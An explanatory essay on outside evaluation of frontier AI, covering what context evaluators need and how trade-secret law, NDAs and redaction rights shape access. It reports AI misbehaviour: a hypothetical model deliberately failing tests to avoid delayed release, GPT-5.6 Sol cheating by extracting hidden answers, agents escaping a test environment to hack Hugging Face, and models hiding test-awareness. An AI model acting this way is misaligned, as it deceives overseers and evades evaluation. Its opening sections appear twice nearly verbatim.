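# Why AI developers withhold information from outside evaluators, and whether their reasons hold up

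## What do evaluators ask to see, and who can refuse them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or building weapons. They also invite outsiders to test the models. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, a nonprofit and one of the best-known evaluators, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing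 a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper written with Google's support.

According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees three jobs for outside evaluators: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and adding staff and skills the developer lacks. An evaluator who only adds capacity needs just the model and a set of tests. One who confirms the developer's work must see that work, and so needs what evaluators call context, which is everything beyond the model's answers that helps them interpret a test. Developers share only some of this context, which includes the model's reasoning, details of its training, the design of its safeguards, the company's internal results and documents, and talks with its staff.

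### What a low score can mean

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a new model 100 exercises in breaking into computer systems. The model solves 12, while skilled people solve about 60. The evaluator would like to report that the model is a poor hacker.

Suppose the evaluator can also read the model's reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ordinary users often see only a summary of it. On 30 of the failed exercises, the model found the security hole, wrote that a high score might delay its release, and then gave an answer it knew to be wrong. Its real score is therefore at least 42, and it may have deliberately failed tests of abilities other than hacking too.

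Or suppose the traces look honest, but the version tested had an extra filter that blocked anything resembling attack code, including 30 correct answers. The figure of 12 then describes the model and filter together. It is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could get out of the product, but not to what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what a customer could do after getting around the filter.

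Or suppose there was no such filter and no cheating, but the developer's own engineers already use a stronger version that solves 55. The score of 12 is then accurate, but it doesn't measure the more dangerous model, which no outsider has tested.

Each of these calls for a different response. If the model failed deliberately, there is reason to re-examine its training, and if a filter is involved, there is reason to try to break it. If the stronger model is internal, somebody should find out who uses it and who monitors that use. Nobody can tell from the number alone which response is needed.

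The invented details have real counterparts. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a released model's safeguards can hide how capable it is. They add that reasoning traces help to distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks from internal models may arise long before release, for instance if a misaligned model tampers with the training of its successor.

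A score can also come out too high. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheated tasks were thrown out (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share.

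Reasoning traces alone can't always show whether a model noticed it was being tested. Apollo Research also tested Sol before release, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol wrote far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, that it knew it was being tested. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and no longer write that it does. An evaluator who has only the traces can't easily tell which. An obvious question is whether the developer penalised the model in training for what it wrote in its traces, since a model trained that way may learn to leave such thoughts out. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrains from such training. Developers complain that evaluators always want more, and one request for context does lead to another in this way.

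### The kinds of context

When METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it thought large risks were unlikely, but mainly because of what it already knew about models of that generation. It did not believe that its own tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, were enough to rule such risks out. A year later, METR had much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and gave it a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in-house.

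Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to steal the answers to a benchmark. METR responded with a list of what independent investigators of such incidents would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. With what METR and others have asked for elsewhere, it comes to roughly this:

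| What evaluators ask for | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces | Whether the model could not do a task, refused it, or failed on purpose, and whether it cheated on the tasks it passed |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who got round the filters, could do with the model |
| The strongest internal model | Whether staff already use something more dangerous than the version on test |
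| The developer's own test results and methods | Whether inside and outside results agree, and what nobody has tested |
| Training details, including searches of the training data | Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, and how often similar incidents happened along the way |
| Safeguard and monitoring designs | Whether the company would notice misbehaviour, and in which of its systems |
| Complete transcripts of incidents | What the model did, under what conditions, and whether it tried to deceive anyone |
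| Interviews with staff | How the company acts in practice when something goes wrong |

Not every evaluator needs every row. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent needs the version without safeguards far more than interviews with staff. Evaluators who study control need more of the rows. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make before continuing: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect such reasoning. An evaluator with only the finished model can check the claim about test results with some confidence, but has to take the developer's word for most of the rest. Apollo wants this work, so it has an interest in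 saying that the work needs deep access, but I don't think that makes its list of claims less sensible.

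## What do evaluators ask to see, and who can refuse them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or building weapons. They also invite external evaluators to test them. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Governments also test models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and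 Cuthbert, 2026), written with Google's support, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees three jobs for outside evaluators, according to Hurel and colleagues: confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and adding staff and skills the developer lacks. An evaluator who only adds capacity can work with just the model and a set of tests, but one who has to confirm the developer's work also needs context, meaning everything beyond the model's answers that helps an evaluator interpret a test. Context includes the model's reasoning, details of its training, the design of its safeguards, the company's internal results and documents, and talks with its staff, and developers share only some of it.

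### What a low score can mean

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a new model 100 exercises in breaking into computer systems. The model solves 12, while skilled people solve about 60. The evaluator would like to report that the model is bad at hacking.

Suppose the evaluator can also read the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ordinary users often see only a summary of it. On 30 of the failed exercises, the model found the security hole, wrote that a high score might delay its release, and then deliberately gave a wrong answer. Its real score is therefore at least 42. Its results on tests of other abilities are also in doubt, because it may have deliberately failed those too.

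Or suppose the traces look honest, but the tested version had an extra filter that blocked anything resembling attack code, including 30 correct answers. The figure of 12 then reflects the model and filter together. It is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could get from the product, but not to what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what a customer could do after getting around the filter.

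Or suppose there was no such filter and no deliberate failure, but the developer's engineers already use a stronger version that solves 55. The score of 12 is then accurate, but it doesn't measure the more dangerous model, which no outsider has tested.

Each of these calls for a different response, and nobody can tell from the number alone which one is needed. Deliberate failure is a reason to review the model's training, and a filter is a reason to test whether it can be bypassed. If the stronger model is internal, somebody should find out who uses it and who monitors that use.

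The invented details have real counterparts. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that a released model's safeguards can hide how capable it is, and add that reasoning traces help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a true limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks from internal models may arise long before release, for instance if a misaligned model tries to sabotage its successor.

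A score can also come out too high. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating attempts were thrown out (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared but could have withheld.

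Reasoning traces also have limits. Apollo Research had early access to Sol too, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor GPT-5.5 did. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and no longer write that down. An evaluator who has only the traces can't easily tell which, so the obvious next step is to ask whether the developer penalised the model in training for what it wrote in them, since that may teach a model to leave such things out. (METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrains from such training.) One request for context leads to another in this way, so a developer who complains that evaluators always want more has a point.

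### The kinds of context

METR gained much more access in about a year. METR (2025) thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks, but mainly because of what it already knew about models of that generation. It did not think its own tests or the results OpenAI had shared were enough to rule out every large-scale risk. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and shared a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

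Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to steal the answers to a benchmark. METR responded with a list of what independent investigators of such incidents would need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Together with what METR and others have sought elsewhere, it comes to roughly this:

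| What evaluators ask for | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces | Whether the model could not do a task, refused it, or failed on purpose, and whether it cheated on the tasks it passed |
| A version without safeguards | What a thief, or a user who got round the filters, could do with the model |
| The strongest internal model | Whether staff already use something more dangerous than the version on test |
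| The developer's own test results and methods | Whether inside and outside results agree, and what nobody has tested |
| Training details, including searches of the training data | Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, and how often similar incidents happened along the way |
| Safeguard and monitoring designs | Whether the company would notice misbehaviour, and in which of its systems |
| Complete transcripts of incidents | What the model did, under what conditions, and whether it tried to deceive anyone |
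| Interviews with staff | How the company acts in practice when something goes wrong |

Not every evaluator needs every row. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent needs the version without safeguards far more than interviews with staff. Rows are harder to leave out for questions about control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that no model attempted it while in use inside the company, and that someone would detect reasoning of that kind. An evaluator with only the finished model can work on the claim about test results but has to take the developer's word for most of the rest. Apollo wants to do this work, so it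 has an interest in concluding that the work needs deep access, but its list of claims is still sensible.

Even the claim about test results is hard to trust without knowing how the model was trained. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so full access would not guarantee a clear answer either.

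Evaluators ask for time as well as information. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. Its first look at the Hugging Face hack was based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises (report opening reposted by beSpacific, 2026, as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

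### Who decides

The developer is usually the one who can refuse an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Otherwise access depends on goodwill and contract, and a company can refuse at any stage. It can decline to invite an evaluator, offer the released model but withhold the internal one, or answer only some questions.

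AI developers have recently agreed to a lot voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the OpenAI agreements but remarked that no one was forcing the company to do anything. He also judged that the agreements fell short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

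Three contract terms come up repeatedly. A non-disclosure agreement bars the recipient of information from sharing it. A redaction right lets the developer remove its non-public information from an evaluator's report. A publication veto lets the developer prevent the report from being released.

The three are easy to confuse, because a company can hold all of them or use one to get the effect of another. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR remained free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight". So a plain promise of secrecy can work as a veto over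 findings that depend on confidential information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff members, worked on stricter terms. They disclosed in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much deeper access. Anthropic again had the right to redact, but this time METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.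 That clause is valuable because readers can discount a conclusion for missing evidence only if they know the evidence is missing.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, sent AI companies a questionnaire that listed several possible arrangements for publishing outside evaluators' findings. Under one, evaluators could publish without the company's approval once the model was released. Under another, they could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their findings. Under a third, the company promised in advance to reprint an independently written report in full.

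A company's power to refuse can change a report even if the company never uses it. The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve its publication, but each could leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, which gave it something close to a veto. METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them.

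### Refusing whom?

A developer can withhold information from the evaluator, from a government or from the public, and people who argue about "transparency" often confuse the three. The *Frontier Risk Report* separated the evaluator's access from public disclosure. METR first wrote a private report for each company, then each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and then METR wrote the public version.

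Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) relies on the same distinction. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic treats these as reasons not to publish the material, but not as reasons to keep outsiders from seeing it.

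A government institute may test a model just as METR does, and in the United States the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has made voluntary testing agreements with developers. But the same government can also regulate the company, sue it or buy from it, so a company might tell an evaluator things it would rather not tell a ministry. Evaluators and governments aren't always separate, since METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office and counts the UK institute among its funders. Before sharing information with an evaluator, a developer may reasonably want to know who else could receive it.

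### Four questions for any refusal

Developers give many reasons for withholding context, from trade secrets to the danger of helping terrorists. The same four questions apply to each reason.

1. What harm would follow from disclosure, and who would cause it?
2. Does the withheld item carry that harm?
3. Does the harm come from the evaluator seeing the item, or only from publication?
4. Would a narrower form of disclosure still answer the evaluator's question?

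The developer of the invented model with the filter might refuse, on security grounds, to let the evaluator examine the filter at all. Charnock and colleagues name several risks of giving evaluators access to such a system. Attackers could exploit a leak, an evaluator could misuse what it learned, or the company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. An attacker who learns how to beat the filter endangers everybody, whereas embarrassment harms the company, and if the behaviour is real, the public is arguably better off knowing about it.

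Whether a developer's reason for withholding information holds up depends on the item requested as well as the harm feared. A list of prompts that get past the filter would immediately help an attacker, but the share of attacks the filter catches would help very little, so the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding only the list. Considering the specific item can also support the developer's refusal, even when the item looks harmless. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that an outsider can use log-probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word, to reconstruct facts about the model's size and architecture.

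Most of the harms developers fear would occur only if the information spread beyond the evaluator. METR (2026), in a post on how it protects confidential information, describes six levels of secrecy, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a rule that only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its output. Such measures can fail, and whether they would stop a determined thief is a serious question. Still, a reason not to publish information does not necessarily justify withholding it from a few people under contract. An exception is the evaluator who works for several rival companies and unintentionally carries know-how from one to the next. Redacting the final report would not prevent this harm, because it comes from the evaluator having seen the information.

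Whether narrower disclosure is enough depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. If the evaluator wants to know whether the score of 12 came from the model or the filter, the developer can switch the filter off for the test and keep the filter's design private. This also carries a risk, since a malicious evaluator could misuse the unfiltered model, but the developer can run the model on its own computers and record every request. If the evaluator wants to know whether a skilled attacker could get past the filter, testing the unfiltered model doesn't help. The evaluator then needs either the filter's design or a lot of time to attack the filter without it. If the developer refuses both, people have to trust that the filter works.

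## Does showing trade secrets to an evaluator put them at risk?

A developer's simplest reason for refusing an evaluator is that the information is worth money and belongs to the company. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the design that most language models share. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In the same passage, it says it plans to show more technical details to outside parties who can advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. So OpenAI cited competition as a reason to keep the details from the public, but was willing to show some of them to selected outsiders.

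Anthropic makes the same distinction today for information about computing power and training. But the companies also worry about the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

A company that shares a trade secret with an evaluator can mostly avoid the risk of losing its legal rights to it, but the risk that a rival will learn the secret is harder to rule out.

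### What the law protects

US federal law defines a trade secret in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue under that definition. Almost any business or technical information can qualify if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets sets much the same test.

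A trade secret has to be valuable because it is secret. A training method that saves a third of the computing power can easily qualify, but information doesn't qualify merely because it is embarrassing. If a company published that its model lied to testers in 4% of trials, it might lose customers, but a rival couldn't build anything with the figure. Failed research is a harder case. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, says that the results of expensive research proving that a process will not work can also be valuable. A list of failed training experiments could therefore be a trade secret, and so could a safety finding if rivals could learn from it which method to avoid.

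According to the same comment, controlled disclosure of a trade secret to employees and licensees is consistent with secrecy. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to its regulator, the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses the right to a trade secret by disclosing it to others "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

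A non-disclosure agreement obliges an evaluator to keep what it sees secret. A developer that shows METR its training recipe under such an agreement, and limits who sees it, still has a trade secret. If someone at METR passed the recipe on, the developer could sue METR and any rival that knew or should have known where the recipe came from. A badly drafted contract can still put the secret at risk, for instance if the obligation expires while the information is valuable. But lawyers can fix that, so it's a weak reason to refuse an evaluator.

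The stronger worry is that a lawsuit would come after the secret had leaked and might not make up for the loss. METR is funded by donations and couldn't repay a company for a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer would also have to prove the leak. The law lets rivals discover the same idea independently or work it out by studying the product, and several labs are working on the same problems. If one of them adopted a better training method six months after an evaluator visited a competitor, it might have learned of the method through a leak or thought of it independently.

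### What a rival could use

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) divides valuable information into two kinds. Diffuse information, such as training data, is valuable only in bulk. A developer can protect it by having evaluators work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. Concentrated information fits into a few sentences. Apollo's examples include algorithmic details, the model's architecture and the sources of data for reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers). Technical controls can't make an evaluator forget this information, so the usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

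A collection of trade secrets can be worth a lot to a rival. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a full year of improvements at once could reach the same performance with about 35% of the computing power. On a hypothetical $300 million training run, it would save about $190 million. An evaluator is unlikely to see a whole year of improvements, but one good idea could still be worth millions. The estimate also implies that secrets lose value quickly, which is why Apollo suggests that evaluators and developers practise on an old training run, where a leak would matter less.

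Rivals could also learn a lot from a few numbers showing how a developer divides its computing power between projects. If they knew that it had moved 40% of its chips to one line of research, they could tell what it thought was working. But an evaluator can often manage with a ratio instead of the actual amounts. OpenAI did something similar in its GPT-4 report to show that it had predicted the model's performance in training from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It published the curve with GPT-4's computing power set to 1, so readers could check the prediction without learning the actual amount.

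The proportions of a training dataset and the methods used to select it are often more sensitive than the list of sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's public list of sources for its Claude 4 models, which includes web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations with users who had agreed to it, and data Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic calls the combination a "proprietary mix". An evaluator who is worried about biological weapons may not need the full proportions. Charnock and colleagues describe a middle level of disclosure, in which the developer reveals what share of the data has both peaceful and harmful uses and estimates how much of it got past the filters. Only their most generous level includes the full composition and the selection methods, which competitors could copy.

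Other facts would barely help a rival. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the model's architecture but disclosed that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, so OpenAI dropped the result. It also disclosed that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model on some of the training problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions. That second fact is a small clue to how the model was trained, but OpenAI was evidently willing to disclose it. Such facts can change how an evaluator interprets a score. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, which would be less impressive if the training data contained many similar drawings.

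Which version of the model the evaluator tested is another fact with little commercial value. A precise description could give away some of the architecture, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that an arbitrary identification number would do. Evaluators need one because a developer could otherwise submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more capable one. (The number helps only if the developer uses it honestly, and checking that is a separate problem.)

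| Item | Worth to a rival | What might satisfy the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training methods | High, and easy to remember | Part of a training run, or an old run |
| Division of computing power | High, since it shows the company's strategy | Ratios |
| Training data | High in bulk, low in small samples | Searches on the developer's machines, or shares by topic |
| Safeguard designs | Some, though attackers would gain more | Performance figures, or supervised testing |
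| Whether a test leaked into training | Low | A yes or no for each test, with the method of checking |
| Which version was tested | Almost none | An arbitrary number |
| Whether internal results agree with the evaluator's | Almost none | A signed statement |

Developers have already given signed statements of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement reveals none of the company's know-how, but the evaluator has to trust it.

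The remaining difficulty is that some valuable information is also necessary for evaluation. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Apollo plans to inspect training, but an evaluator can't make sense of reinforcement learning records without knowing what the training rewarded, some of its technical settings, and how the developer dealt with bad attempts. The Frontier Model Forum also says that perfectly reproducing a developer's own tests may be infeasible where the methods depend on "company-sensitive IP".

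To reduce the exposure, Apollo suggests that the developer could share only the data used between two nearby points in training, if the model's behaviour changed markedly between them. Or the evaluator could write instructions for an automated search, and the developer could run it and return the scores. Apollo acknowledges that improving the instructions would almost certainly require seeing some raw data. Limiting what evaluators see therefore makes a leak less damaging, but a few outsiders would still learn valuable information.

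### How an honest evaluator can leak a secret

An evaluator could sell secrets, and intruders could steal them from its computers, but they can also leak through someone who means no harm.

The same evaluator often works for several competing companies. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Charnock and colleagues worry in particular about tacit knowledge, which people pick up without writing it down. An evaluator at one lab might see engineers solve a training problem by changing the order of the data. A month later, at a second lab with the same problem, she might ask whether anyone has looked at the order of the data. Without knowingly breaking a confidence, she would have given the second lab a useful hint. But experience across companies is also one of the main reasons to use outside evaluators. Apollo argues that evaluators can build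 expertise in detecting scheming because they can spread the research across several developers.

METR limits this risk by keeping its projects separate, but the labs have discussed stricter rules. According to Reuters, these include having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers could catch someone copying files, but they couldn't stop an evaluator from remembering an idea, and staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

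A ban on simultaneous work would address the problem of hints, but it would leave fewer evaluators for each developer. METR lists about 25 technical staff, so dividing them among five developers would leave about five for each. A big firm could manage such a ban more easily but may have other conflicts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Accenture as an evaluator and acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. Accenture is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments in many industries to use AI, so it would presumably have to keep its evaluators apart from colleagues who advise clients on which AI to buy.

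Evaluators also change jobs, and developers have limited legal means to stop them from joining a competitor. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't forbid someone to take a job, and it can attach conditions to the job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because they know one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. But the developers' own engineers know far more than any evaluator does and can move to rival labs under the same rules, so a few dozen evaluators probably add little to the risk.

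Friendships could also spread information, since people talk to their friends about work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges, a blogger who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, takes this as evidence that METR isn't independent. METR gives new staff individual confidentiality training, with mock questioning, and logs slips and near-misses. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a rule excluding staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. This mainly protects Apollo's judgement, but it also removes one motive for passing on information.

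A published finding can help rivals even when the evaluator omits the secret. Suppose a report says that a lab's models improved unusually fast because of one change to training, and that the change, which the report doesn't describe, also made the models harder to monitor. Rivals would then know that such a change exists and have some idea of where to look for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

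Developers usually protect their secrets by keeping the right to redact evaluators' reports. OpenAI told Reuters that it usually removes secret details and lets reviewers say when it has made large cuts (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). METR's *Frontier Risk Report* stated that, except where it explicitly noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That report covered four rivals, so it's decent evidence that an evaluator can publish useful findings about competitors without revealing their secrets.

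Denials can leak information too. If a journalist asks an evaluator every month whether it is testing a particular company's unreleased model, and the answer is "no" for nine months and "no comment" in the tenth, the journalist has learned that a test is under way. METR warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, which "reveals information by exclusion". It gives them standard replies to sensitive questions and lets them comment on developers only using public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should avoid saying that no lab has a model close to some level of ability, because listeners would assume the speaker had seen all the models. METR also warns them about calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays, thin walls, and betting on prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of.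 These precautions are small, but they prevent staff from correcting a false rumour if doing so would reveal what they have or haven't seen.

### How courts let outsiders read source code

Software companies already show their secrets to people they have much more reason to distrust than an evaluator. When one company sues another for patent infringement, the accused company often has to let its opponent's hired experts read its source code. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. Under that order, the company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a secured room. The expert can't copy files but can ask for paper copies of limited portions. The expert can't be a past or current employee of either company or their competitors, or expect to become one. Under an optional clause,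 people who have seen the most sensitive technical material can't help write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

This arrangement sometimes fails. In the patent fight between Apple and Samsung, a junior lawyer failed to fully redact an expert's report, and Samsung employees were able to read terms of Apple's licence agreement with Nokia. In 2014 a judge of the same court ordered Samsung's law firm to pay more than $2 million. The courts nevertheless kept letting outsiders read confidential material.

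Several of these rules would carry over to AI evaluation. Charnock and colleagues recommend review rooms, escorts, background checks and accounts that expire automatically, all of which companies in other industries already use. The patent rule is the most interesting because it deals with concentrated secrets. The court can't make an expert forget an algorithm, so it restricts what the expert may do with the knowledge afterwards. An evaluator who had read a developer's training recipe could similarly promise not to work on training models for a competitor for a year or two. A ban on working at two labs at once is weaker, since it ends when the evaluator leaves the first lab. But a longer restriction would make it harder to recruit evaluators, many of whom might like to work at a lab one day, and California law might limit such promises.

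Trade secrets are harder to protect in an outside evaluation than in court, for two reasons. A judge can directly punish anyone who violates a court order, but a developer has to sue an evaluator who breaks a contract. And an expert witness can discuss the code in a sealed report, which only has to persuade the court, but an evaluator writes for the public, so someone still has to decide which sentences would reveal the secret.

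## Why did Anthropic redact most of the key evidence in METR's 2026 report?

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

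This reason goes further than ordinary trade secrecy. If a drinks company's recipe leaks, the company loses sales, but hardly anyone else suffers. Anthropic worries that publishing the evidence would help rivals build powerful AI sooner, and if that is dangerous, the harm falls on everyone. Someone with no interest in Anthropic's profits could therefore support the redactions. But almost anything a lab knows about research might help another lab go faster, so the same reason could justify hiding nearly all of it.

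### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and much of that work goes into building the next model. If the next model is better at research, it can speed up development of the one after that. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI would build better AI with little human help. Even a milder version shortens the time available to find problems in one model before the next arrives. Outsiders can't measure this speedup by watching product launches, because a lab may not have released its strongest model.

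METR therefore needed internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented". The access covered measurements from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning, as well as Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

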